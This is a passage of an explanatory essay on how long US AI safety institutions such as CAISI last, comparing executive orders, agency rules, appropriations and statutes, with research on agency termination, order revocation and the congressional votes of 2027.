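# Statutes, executive orders and the durability of AI safety institutions

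## What it means for a government institution to last

An artificial intelligence (AI) safety institution is a public body, programme or set of rules through which a government tests AI systems or limits how companies build and release them. Most are only a few years old. The best-known American one is a small unit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, it began in 2023 under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, continued under President Trump, and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although legislation before Congress still uses the abbreviation CAISI.

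A new government can keep the AI safety institutions it inherits, rename them, abolish them, or leave them in place without funding. Legal form may be one reason some last longer than others, because a president can cancel an earlier president's order alone, whereas only Congress can repeal a law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has led the effort in the House of Representatives to write CAISI into statute, argues that it is unhealthy for every administration to start a new agency. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing that he agreed. They have in mind codification, which means writing into statute a body or practice that executive action created.

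### The four parts of durability

Durability is the extent to which an institution keeps its legal existence, task, capacity and powers after its creators lose office. Legal existence is the simplest to check, because a valid legal act either still establishes the body or does not. The task is the work the body is meant to do, and capacity is its staff and money. Powers allow the body to make demands of others, such as requiring a company to hand over documents or delay a product's release. Many research bodies have never had such powers.

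An institution can keep its legal existence while losing nearly everything else, a process called hollowing out. Suppose that a legislature passes a law creating an Office of Model Testing, with eighty staff, a duty to examine the most capable AI models before release, and the power to demand a developer's internal test results. Then the government changes. The new minister leaves the law alone but appoints no director and does not replace staff who leave. After two years, eleven people remain, and they are writing a guide to help small firms buy AI software because the minister asked for one. The office still has the legal power to demand test results, but it cannot use that power because only a director can sign a demand.

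An institution can also be abolished in law while its staff carry on its work. Libgober (2020), in *Agency Failure and Individual Accountability*, describes the Commodity Exchange Authority, a unit of the US Agriculture Department that had regulated grain futures since 1922. After heavy criticism of its performance, Congress replaced it in 1974 with a grander agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and moved the staff across, so they went on regulating futures from a better position. Libgober also used about 200 million federal employment records from 1974 to 2016 to trace the careers of people at agencies that Congress had closed after complaints that special interests had captured them. Most often, closure made no discernible difference to their employment.

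Scholars of public administration have long disagreed about what counts as the end of an organization. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) reviewed twelve studies and found two broad approaches. Researchers interested in political control of the bureaucracy tend to count most structural changes as terminations, sometimes even a new name, because politicians assert themselves through such changes. Those interested in how organizations adapt count only outright disbandment. The NIST unit has ended twice since 2023 under the widest definition and never under the narrowest. Because definitions vary this much, termination rates from different studies are hard to compare.

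To judge whether an agency has survived, the political scientist David Lewis looks for a combination of changes in name, function and distance from the president. CAISI's name has changed, and its staff have lately moved closer to the White House, so on his test its survival depends on whether its work has changed. In 2025 FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, judged that its primary role was more or less the same. Kuipers and colleagues would stop describing agencies as living or dying and study "transitions" instead. Asking about each of the four parts of durability separately serves much the same purpose.

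In November 2026 CAISI still existed legally, but its capacity was limited. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that it received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent head. One director had lost the post within days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (PYMNTS, 2026).

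The evidence about the centre's task is less clear. The Associated Press also found that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had begun to ask why in August. Yet on 16 October the centre and two federal security agencies issued voluntary guidance on preparing for AI agents that take significant actions without being told to, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out in detail. The centre therefore seems to have stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform, but not all of its work. It had few powers to lose, since its access to companies' models began as a voluntary arrangement.

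### Instruments, from the easiest to undo to the hardest

A US federal statute starts as a bill in the House of Representatives or the Senate. A committee normally examines and amends it before the whole chamber votes. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president then signs it or vetoes it; two thirds of each chamber can override a veto. In the Senate, most bills also need the votes of sixty of the hundred senators to end debate. A bill lapses if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress, and its sponsors must start again. Each stage at which one actor can stop a change in the law is called a veto point. Repealing a statute takes a new statute, so a repeal must pass the same veto points.

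The elections of November 2026 illustrate how high this barrier is. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democrats' new majorities at at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. These majorities are large by recent standards, but they are four votes short of ending debate in the Senate and well short of the 290 representatives and 67 senators needed to override a veto if every member votes. Democrats alone therefore could not create or repeal a federal AI law against President Trump's wishes.

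An executive order is a written directive to federal agencies. A president creates one by signing it, and the same president or any successor can revoke it by signing another, but it cannot change a statute. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which requires the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", but only "to the maximum extent permitted by law" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The Pentagon renamed its AI office within seven weeks. Under Marine Corps guidance, however, the new term covers the same technologies as the statutory definition of AI, and the existing rules on security, privacy and procurement still apply (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, 2026).

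A departmental decision is only slightly harder to reverse. A cabinet secretary can set up, rename or reorganise a unit under the department's existing general powers, and the next secretary can undo the change. A president who wants it undone must persuade or replace the secretary, which is rarely a serious obstacle. CAISI in its 2025 form rests on such a decision. NIST (2025) records that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the reform of the institute at Trump's direction.

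An institution's chain of command can change in the same way. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by the news site The Information, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre in the spring of 2026, and by October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that political pressure might alter or mute the centre's findings, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. Both could be right, since the centre could gain capacity even as political pressure changed its task.

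An agency rule is a regulation with the force of law, which an agency issues under power that a statute gives it. The agency must usually publish a proposal, take public comments and explain its final choice. To withdraw the rule, it must normally repeat this procedure and give reasons that will hold up if someone sues. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 also lets Congress cancel recent rules by simple majority, subject to the president's signature or an override of a veto. Agencies can sometimes move faster by issuing an interim rule, which usually takes effect before they have weighed the comments. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department did so on 16 November 2026 to address a loophole through which Chinese developers rented computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres.

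An appropriation is a law that provides money to spend, usually for one fiscal year, which for the US government runs from October to September. Cancelling it early generally takes another law, but it expires if nobody acts. Renewal needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president (or enough votes to override a veto), so opponents who control any one of the three may be able to end a body's funding by withholding agreement. The veto points that protect a statute from repeal therefore make funding harder to keep, and the body's supporters have to secure it again each year.

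The authorizing statute, or authorization, is the hardest kind of legal basis to undo. It creates a body or programme and may cap its funding, but it does not provide the money. Congress needs the president's agreement or a veto override both to pass such a statute and to repeal it, though a statute can also set its own expiry date. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee voted unanimously on 25 June 2026 for Obernolte's bill to codify CAISI. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. For fiscal 2026, Congress had appropriated up to $10 million. Obernolte called $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование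 ИИ* (2026) reports that a bill from that summer revived the higher figure, also as an authorization, for 2027 to 2029, and that House Republicans hoped to pass it before the new Congress convened on 3 January 2027.

An institution can also keep its funding after its legal authorization lapses. The Renegotiation Board, a federal commission that recovered excess profits from defence contractors, needed frequent renewal by Congress, and in 1976 the renewal failed. Libgober recounts that Congress nevertheless kept funding the Board until March 1979, and that it closed when the funding ended. While its legal authority was unclear, the Board recovered more than it had in the years before and issued new rules of doubtful validity.

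Standards bodies fall outside this ranking. The International Organization for Standardization is a non-governmental federation of national standards bodies. Committees of experts, many of them from companies, write its standards, and its members decide whether to revise or withdraw them. No president can repeal these standards, but they are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. A federal agency that works on standards lacks this independence from politics. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reports that in May 2026 NIST renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organizations that contribute to its work, and gave it a broader focus on measurement, innovation and adoption.

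### Legal form or supporters

There are two rival explanations of why some institutions outlast their founders. The first is that legal form protects them by adding veto points, so a body backed by a statute should outlive an equally popular one that rests on an executive order. The second is that supporters protect them whatever their legal form, because companies, legislators or voters want them and would make trouble for whoever closed them. The AI Safety Institute had no statute of its own and survived a change of president, which seems to support the second explanation. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written by Chris MacKenzie for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, credits the institute's survival to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. That may be right, but an advocacy group has reason to believe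 it, and a new administration might equally keep a small unit because abolishing it is not worth the effort.

The two explanations are hard to separate, because a body with strong supporters is also more likely to obtain a statute. Both help explain the end of the Renegotiation Board. According to Libgober, the Board was safe while it was weak and aimed mainly at small contractors, but once it showed signs of becoming effective, the defence industry had a reason to get rid of it. The industry's interests explain its opposition, but the Board's legal form made it easier to remove, because the industry's allies only had to block a renewal. Had the Board's statute been permanent, they would have needed to get a repeal through both chambers and past President Carter, who supported the Board. The most informative cases are therefore those in which legal form and political support don't match,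 such as a body with powerful supporters and no statute, or a statute that nobody with influence wants to see enforced.

### US federal AI bodies, 2020 to December 2026

- December 2020 to 1 January 2021: Congress passes the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 within the annual defence bill and overrides a veto.
- October and November 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI; the Commerce Department announces the US AI Safety Institute.
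- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- June 2025: The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
- 25 June 2026: The House science committee approves a bill to codify CAISI.
- October to December 2026: Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force (4 October); CAISI's new name, CAISSI, is in use (by 12 October); House Republicans still seek to pass a codification bill (24 November).

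## Executive orders: quick to issue, and which ones survive

A president can start an AI safety programme by executive order in a few weeks, and a successor can cancel the order on the first day in office. But presidents have revoked only about a quarter of the nearly 6,500 orders signed between 1937 and January 2021, according to *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024). For an AI safety institution, it matters which orders are revoked and whether the rest still have any effect.

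### Drafting and signature

Presidents rarely write orders alone. The political scientist Andrew Rudalevige used archival records to trace how orders came about, and Sharece Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* summarises his results. The White House negotiates the text with agencies, sometimes several at once, and some drafts never become orders.

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI went through this process quickly, and its terms changed along the way. A May draft gave the government up to 90 days of access to the most capable AI models before developers shared them with other outside partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30. The final text also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials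 the agencies must consult.

Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not want to impede America's lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had called to warn him that the order would slow innovation. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* adds, citing Politico, that the call surprised White House staff, who believed Sacks supported the order. Although an order needs only the president's signature, anyone who can influence the president may be able to stop it.

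Careful drafting may help an order last, which would make orders issued quickly less durable. Rudalevige found preliminary evidence that orders survive longer when agencies deliberate over them longer and the White House controls the drafting less. But the evidence is thin, and presidents may rush the most disputed orders, which their successors would be more eager to revoke however they were drafted.

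### What an order can and cannot do

Courts accept executive orders as a valid source of authority for agency action, but the president's authority must come from the Constitution or a statute. An order cannot appropriate money, and the June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), applies "subject to the availability of appropriations". For new spending, it directs the White House budget office to check whether existing grant programmes have money available for developers of AI tools that detect software vulnerabilities.

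An order also cannot impose new legal duties on companies unless a statute already gives the president or an agency the power to do so. President Biden's October 2023 order could require reports from AI developers because it relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain powers over industry for national defence. The June 2026 order does not require such reports. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models (the most advanced ones) authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. An agency that wanted to license AI models would therefore need some other legal authority.

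After the president signs an order, agencies carry it out, usually under deadlines. The June order set most of its deadlines at 30 or 60 days. Like most modern orders, it includes a disclaimer that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a company or citizen cannot use it to sue an agency that misses a deadline. The deadlines therefore matter only as long as the White House cares about them.

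### Which orders later presidents revoke

A president can revoke an inherited order or amend it, which keeps it in force with changes. Presidents also "supersede" orders, a vaguer term that can mean either. Thrower's later manuscript *Between Two Fires* finds that presidents altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 in some way, and revoked 31 percent. In his first year, Trump revoked eleven of President Obama's orders, and George W. Bush revoked twenty-five of President Clinton's.

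*To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower 2017) examines what put executive orders at risk of revocation between 1937 and 2013. It uses survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to estimate the chance that a president will revoke an order in each year it remains in force. The analysis accounts for fixed features of the order, such as its length and whether the press covered it. It also accounts for political conditions, including whether the signing president faced a Congress controlled by the other party (divided government), whether the current president did, and how far apart the two presidents were ideologically.

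Orders were more likely to be revoked when the sitting president disagreed with the one who signed them. Those signed under divided government lasted longer, which Thrower attributes to higher quality and wider consensus. In the later manuscript, she found that presidents also alter fewer orders when they face a hostile Congress or strong public disapproval.

Some of these results are less secure than others. Lowande and Poznansky's supplement to *Executive Action that Lasts* lists errors in the 2017 data, including 20 missing revocations and 65 orders matched to the wrong revoking president. Correcting these errors changed the results little, but the choice of control variables could make the effect of each main political condition positive, negative or statistically insignificant. The effect of disagreement between presidents was the most robust.

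They therefore asked the simpler question of whether a president revoked the order during the next full presidential term. The average chance was 11 percent. It rose by about 4.5 percentage points if the next president came from the opposing party, and by about 3 points if the order dated from a time when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. Most orders therefore survive at least one term, even after a change of party. These averages include many orders that few people cared about, so the risk for a prominent order on AI is presumably higher.

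Revocation is also less partisan than its reputation suggests. Most revocations came from a president of the same party as the signer, and in 29 percent of cases the signer revoked the order.

### When revocation comes too late

Lowande and Poznansky add an explanation that has little to do with party politics. They call it outcome immutability, meaning the degree to which an order's results are impractical or much more expensive to reverse. A president can revoke an order to sell public land, but the buyer still owns the land. Later presidents have less reason to revoke such an order because doing so would achieve little.

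To test this, they classified an order as immutable if it released assets or staff that the government could not recover, physically moved or altered property, or designated assets or people for a specific purpose. About 41 percent of orders met the definition. Presidents had revoked 21 percent of the immutable orders and 30 percent of the rest. The gap was about 6.6 percentage points when the researchers looked only at the next term and controlled for political conditions.

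Outcome immutability differs from policy feedback, the process by which a policy changes the interests, resources and beliefs that shape later politics. Lowande and Poznansky use offshore drilling to illustrate the difference. If a president opens an area of seabed to oil companies, they will invest in rigs and fight any attempt to close the area. This is policy feedback, and it makes reversal politically harder. Outcome immutability limits what reversal can accomplish, because closing the area would not put back the oil already pumped out, even if no company objected.

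An order can be immutable in this sense and still be revoked. In 2015, Obama recalled tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers and some other military surplus from local police forces by executive order. Within six months the police had given the equipment up, and the Defense Department had much of it destroyed. Most of the order's effect remained after Trump revoked it in 2017. Over the next eighteen months, the value of controlled equipment in circulation fell slightly, from $1.17 billion to $1.13 billion.

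The statistical evidence has limits. Lowande and Poznansky classified orders by what they told the government to do, and assumed that agencies did it. They sorted 63 percent of the orders automatically, using phrases in the titles. Immutable orders might also survive because they provoke less opposition. The researchers counter that such orders score higher than others on an independent measure of significance, although an order can be significant without being controversial.

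Most of what presidents have ordered on AI does not count as immutable, because it sets up task forces, asks for recommendations or tells agencies to write rules. Across all subjects, only about one in five orders has met the definition since the Reagan administration, compared with a majority before the early 1950s.

### Orders that stay on the books without effect

A low revocation rate is a poor measure of how many orders agencies still follow. Presidents don't have to revoke orders that have served their purpose, so obsolete orders accumulate. In 1986, President Reagan signed one order that revoked more than 360 others, about 23 percent of all the revocations in Thrower's data. The White House described them as "obsolete or inactive". They had counted as surviving orders until then, although revoking them changed almost nothing in practice.

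Other orders fail while still in force, so a count of revocations misses them. On his second day in office in 2009, Obama ordered the Guantánamo Bay prison closed within a year. The order stood for the rest of his presidency, but he never managed to close the prison. Evidence obtained by coercion was hard to use in court, other countries hesitated to accept detainees, and there was political resistance at home.

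### Executive Order 14110 as a test

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Revocation did not automatically undo what agencies had done in the meantime. Three days later, Trump signed another order telling officials to review those actions and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his policy. The order's main products fared differently:

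| Product | After revocation | What it rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of AI developers to report large training runs and safety test results | Ended. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed rule in September 2024 but never completed it | The order itself, which used the Defense Production Act |
| NIST guidance on the risks of generative AI (July 2024) | Remained available | NIST's general powers under statute |
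| AI specialists whom agencies recruited | Revocation dismissed nobody, but recent recruits were exposed to the mass dismissals of probationary staff in early 2025 | Ordinary federal employment |
| Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models (August 2024) | Continued under the renamed institute | Voluntary agreements with the AI Safety Institute |

Outcome immutability explains only part of this. It fits the published guidance best, since companies that have copied a document can keep using it whatever the government does. But NIST could still withdraw or rewrite its own version, and the White House budget office replaced its separate guidance on agencies' use of AI in April 2025. The theory fits the recruits less well, because assigning people to a new purpose counts as immutable under Lowande and Poznansky's definition, yet these people were among the easiest things to lose.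 Either side could have left the testing agreements, so they must have lasted because both the companies and the new administration saw some use in them.

Legal basis better explains which of the order's products survived. The reporting duty depended directly on the order and ended with it. By January 2025, the other products had their own legal basis in an agency's general powers, an employment contract or an agreement with a company. Ending them required a further step from the president, and in some cases he did not want to end them.

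The order's fate loosely fits the statistical pattern, though a single case can't settle whether the theory is right. The next president came from the opposing party and had promised to revoke it, and most of its provisions directed agencies to write rules, reports and guidance, which are easy to reverse. But Biden had signed it under divided government, which should have improved its chances of surviving.

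### The order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, the June order, deals mainly with the danger that advanced AI models will find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may offer the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They may also work with the government to choose those partners.

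Agencies carried out the cybersecurity provisions quickly. On 10 June, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a binding directive to civilian agencies on handling software vulnerabilities. The order also called for a clearinghouse, due on 2 July, to coordinate finding and fixing such vulnerabilities. The White House announced it on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the main legal protections for companies that share information with it came from a 2015 statute authorized only until 30 September 2026. The clearinghouse therefore depended on Congress to renew protections that the president could not provide.

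Progress on access to models is harder to judge. The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, after OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. But it would not disclose the framework's contents or say when companies would start using it, Constantin reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the government had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

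The government had meanwhile begun reviewing models without a finished framework. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes eight weeks of informal review with no published criteria, in which officials applied pressure and companies probably judged that resisting would be worse for them than complying. During this period, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. De Mooy is a critic of the process, but that episode alone suggests that access was less voluntary than the executive order implies. Export controls rest on a statute, so a president can use them to pressure a company even where an executive order creates no duty.

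Secrecy also makes the work hard to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It recommends that federally funded research centres assess the standards and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Either change could make the framework more durable as well as more credible, because more people outside the NSA would know how the tests work and could continue them.

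Some members of Congress want to replace the voluntary arrangement with a legal duty. MeriTalk reports that Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill on 10 November that would require developers to submit covered models to the NSA before deployment. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, developers could deploy the model. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

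Until such a law exists, a later president could end the access framework by revoking the order, or could leave the order in place and stop asking for models. Either way, the software flaws that GOLD EAGLE has helped repair would stay repaired. The classified tests would remain in the NSA's files, where a new administration could use, revise or forget them without the public finding out.

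## Statutes: why repeal is hard and whether statutory agencies live longer

If the framework for testing frontier models rested on a statute, a later president would need Congress's help to end it. Opponents of a bill can stop it by winning at any one veto point. Once the bill becomes law, its supporters gain that advantage, because a repeal has to get through the same veto points.

The president's agreement is often enough to close an agency that rests on executive action, but closing one that Congress created also takes the agreement of the committees that oversee its work, the committees that fund it and majorities in both chambers (Lewis 2004, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*).

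### The votes in the Congress of 2027

In the Congress that convenes in January 2027, the Democrats' Senate total includes independents who sit with them, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains. If every member votes and no Democrat defects, the party needs this many Republicans at each step:

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
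| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass a bill in the Senate | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

A bill with bipartisan sponsors could plausibly attract four Republican senators. Overriding a veto would be much harder, because a quarter of Republican senators and more than a sixth of Republican representatives would have to vote against a president of their own party.

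The same thresholds protect laws already in force. Suppose Congress writes CAISI into statute in 2027, and a Republican who wants to abolish it wins the presidency in 2028. Republicans would have to win back the House and then get sixty votes in the Senate. Starting from 44 seats, they would need to gain sixteen more or persuade some Democrats to join them.

The sixty-vote threshold stops bills that a majority supports. On 14 July 2026, a motion to begin debate on the annual defence bill failed even though senators voted 50 to 46 in favour, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Bills with support in both parties can clear the threshold easily. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill that deals partly with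 the energy costs of data centres.

However, the sixty-vote threshold is less secure than the veto, because the Constitution requires two thirds for an override, while the threshold for ending debate is only a Senate rule. A Senate majority could abolish it, as earlier majorities did for judges and other nominees. A party that held the presidency and both chambers could then repeal an AI statute without any votes from the other party.

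### Why legislators insulate agencies

Congress can create an agency by statute and also insulate it, which means adding design features that limit the president's control over it, such as fixed terms for its leaders. Two explanations of why legislators do this have dominated the subject since 1989, and Lewis summarises both.

According to Terry Moe, a coalition that enacts a policy knows that an election may soon put its opponents in charge. Interest groups know this too, and they give politicians less credit for a gain that may not last. The coalition therefore locks the policy in with fixed terms, detailed statutory instructions and rules that reserve some seats for the other party.

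Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast start instead with a bargain among the House, the Senate and the president. All three might prefer a new policy to the current one, yet fail to agree because each suspects that the others, especially the president, will later distort it. A promise not to do so has little credibility unless insulation removes the opportunity to break it. For example, a senator might agree to give a federal office power over the release of AI models only if the president could not use that power to punish a company he disliked.

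Lewis objects that both explanations assume the structure will last. Fixed terms are meant to guard against a new majority, but that majority could repeal them along with everything else. The objection is strongest in two-party parliamentary systems, where a new government can legislate easily. Moe and Michael Caldwell argue that politicians in those systems rely less on formal structure and instead deliver a policy's benefits early, spread them widely and organise the recipients, so that reversal becomes politically painful.

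Lewis argues that Congress often has little wish to close an insulated agency. Closing an agency is hard, so Congress tolerates one until the agency's policies move far from what the median legislator (the member with equal numbers on either side) wants. An ordinary agency's policies can swing with each new president. An insulated agency's policies stay closer to what Congress wanted when it created the agency, and the median legislator's views change much more slowly than the presidency does, so Congress is more likely to keep tolerating the insulated agency.

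As a senator in the 1930s, Harry Truman wanted the independent Interstate Commerce Commission, rather than a cabinet department, to regulate the country's waterways, because "Transportation should be no political football." As president, he complained that transport policy was fragmented and unresponsive, and he came to support a single department under his own control.

### How long federal agencies last

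Scholars used to treat government agencies as close to immortal. In 1976, Herbert Kaufman reported that only 27 of the 421 federal organizations he examined had ended. But he examined only organizations that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed any that were created and ended between those years.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this problem by following every agency in the government's official manual that began between 1946 and 1997, apart from advisory bodies, research institutions and a few other types. By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 agencies had ended, which is 59 percent, although the article gives 62.

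He then estimated what affected an agency's risk of closure in a given year. The risk was about 67 percent higher when the president came from a different party than the one in office when the agency began. It was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. When an agency created under one party's full control came under the other's, its risk more than tripled. Agencies that Congress created faced about half the risk of those based on executive action.

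On these estimates, divided government makes 2027 and 2028 relatively safe for a federal AI body, and the danger is greater if one party wins the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2028. The averages apply only loosely to CAISI, because Lewis left out research institutions and offices too small to be listed in the manual, and CAISI is a small unit that does a good deal of research.

The 59 percent also overstates how much work the government gave up, because Lewis measured how long organizational structures last, and the government nearly always moves a closed agency's functions elsewhere. When it created the Drug Enforcement Administration, for instance, it closed four narcotics agencies. All four count as terminations, even though federal drug enforcement grew stronger.

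### Five ways to protect an agency

The 2004 article uses nearly the same data to test statutory creation alongside four other protections. Congress created 42 percent of the agencies. The rest came from executive orders, departmental orders and reorganization plans, and also lacked most of the other protections. Lewis, citing his work with William Howell, *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), writes that as presidents created more agencies themselves, the executive branch became easier for later presidents to reorganize and cut.

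Lewis modelled the logarithm of each agency's lifespan, so a coefficient of *b* multiplies the typical lifespan by *e* to the power *b*. The coefficient of 0.49 for statutory creation means a typical lifespan about 1.6 times as long. A separate model estimates the yearly risk of closure and accounts for changing political conditions. The last two columns below convert his coefficients into these terms.

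| Protection | Coefficient for lifespan (standard error) | Typical lifetime | Yearly risk of closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 0.49 (0.18) | 1.6 times as long | 46% lower |
| Excluded from presidential reorganization plans | 2.45 (0.77) | 11.6 times as long | 90% lower |
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | 1.41 (0.52) | 4.1 times as long | 70% lower |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 0.43 (0.33) | 1.5 times as long | 37% lower |
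| Party-balance rule for appointments | 1.16 (0.55) | 3.2 times as long | 54% lower |

The advantage of a statute grows with time. In Lewis's simulations, statutory agencies are 10 to 15 percentage points more likely than executive-created ones to survive fifteen years, and 20 to 30 points more likely to survive fifty.

The largest number in the table, the estimated effect of exempting an agency from presidential reorganization plans, is the least useful. For most of the period from 1945 to 1984, presidents could submit plans to merge or abolish agencies, and the plans took effect unless Congress objected in time. Congress exempted some agencies, but only one exempt agency in the data ended, and Lewis warns that the estimate may be too high. The president's authority to make such plans has also lapsed, so an exemption would give a new AI agency no extra protection today.

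The budget estimate has a different weakness, because Lewis knew which agencies were exempt from budget review but not when they became exempt. Some gained the exemption after their creation, and an agency that survives for decades has more time to gain it, so long life may partly explain the exemption.

The estimates for fixed terms and party balance matter most for Lewis's theory. Neither feature makes an agency much harder to abolish, since Congress can repeal a fixed term in the same bill as everything else. If agencies with these features last longer, the likely reason is that Congress prefers their policies. But the estimate for fixed terms is not statistically significant at the usual level, and only 23 agencies had party-balance rules. Lewis also had no direct measure of agencies' policies, so he assumed that insulated agencies stayed closer to what Congress wanted. The evidence that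 agencies created by statute last longer is stronger than the evidence for his explanation. Fixed terms also protect officials only if the president cannot remove them.

Another result is relevant to proposals for an independent AI safety agency, such as the one that Crowell & Moring attribute to Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan. Boards and commissions by themselves typically lasted about half as long as agencies with a single head (a coefficient of −0.69). If a commission also had fixed terms and a party-balance rule, the three coefficients would add up to 0.90, or about two and a half times the lifetime of a single-headed agency with neither protection. Congress would therefore gain little durability by creating a commission without those rules.

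How long an agency lasts also depends on what it does. Regulatory agencies had about a 48 percent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 25 percent for other agencies, and the coefficient for regulation was nearly twice the coefficient for statutory creation. CAISI is not a regulator, so a statute alone would not give it this advantage.

### New Deal agencies and the effect of age

*The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) tested Lewis's findings on 63 federal bodies created in President Franklin Roosevelt's first term. All began during the same economic crisis, under one president and a Congress controlled by his party, so their starting conditions varied much less than those of Lewis's agencies. Just over half lasted no more than twelve years, and sixteen still existed in 2007.

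Partisan opponents ended few of these bodies. Of those that ended, 83 percent did so under a Democratic president and a Democratic Congress. The eight relief organizations, which dealt with poverty and unemployment, lasted only about eight years on average, probably because they lost their purpose as the crisis passed.

Agencies that Congress created by law lasted 37 years on average, compared with 23 years for all the others. The eight based on executive or departmental orders averaged only eight and a half years. But once Boin and colleagues accounted for other differences between the agencies, creation by law had no statistically significant effect on how long they lasted.

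This weakens Lewis's case less than it may appear, because the estimates rest on so few bodies that they are very imprecise. In the fuller of the two models, the yearly risk is still about 30 percent lower for bodies created by law than for those created by order. That is the direction Lewis found, though chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

Some protections work differently as a body ages. Where a feature's effect changed over time, Boin and colleagues let it vary with the logarithm of the body's age, *t*. The estimated effect of being a board or commission on the logarithm of the risk of closure was 3.447 − 1.851 ln *t*. This is positive for young bodies, meaning a higher risk of closure, and becomes negative after about six and a half years. Independence from any larger department followed the same pattern and became an advantage after about five and a half years.

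Sunset clauses, which set a date for a body to end, had no significant effect on survival, and some bodies outlived their end dates. Boin and colleagues suggest that a fixed end date may lead critics to leave a body alone, or lead its staff to work to prove that the government needs it.

They conclude that designers should give an organization room to adapt, because no combination of legal features guarantees survival. This is a reason not to write an AI body's tasks too narrowly into law. CAISI, which dates from 2023, is also at an age when independence made New Deal bodies more vulnerable. Leaving it inside NIST for a few more years may therefore be safer than making it a separate agency now, though it would be rash to apply a turning point from the 1930s directly.

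### Statutes and the support behind them

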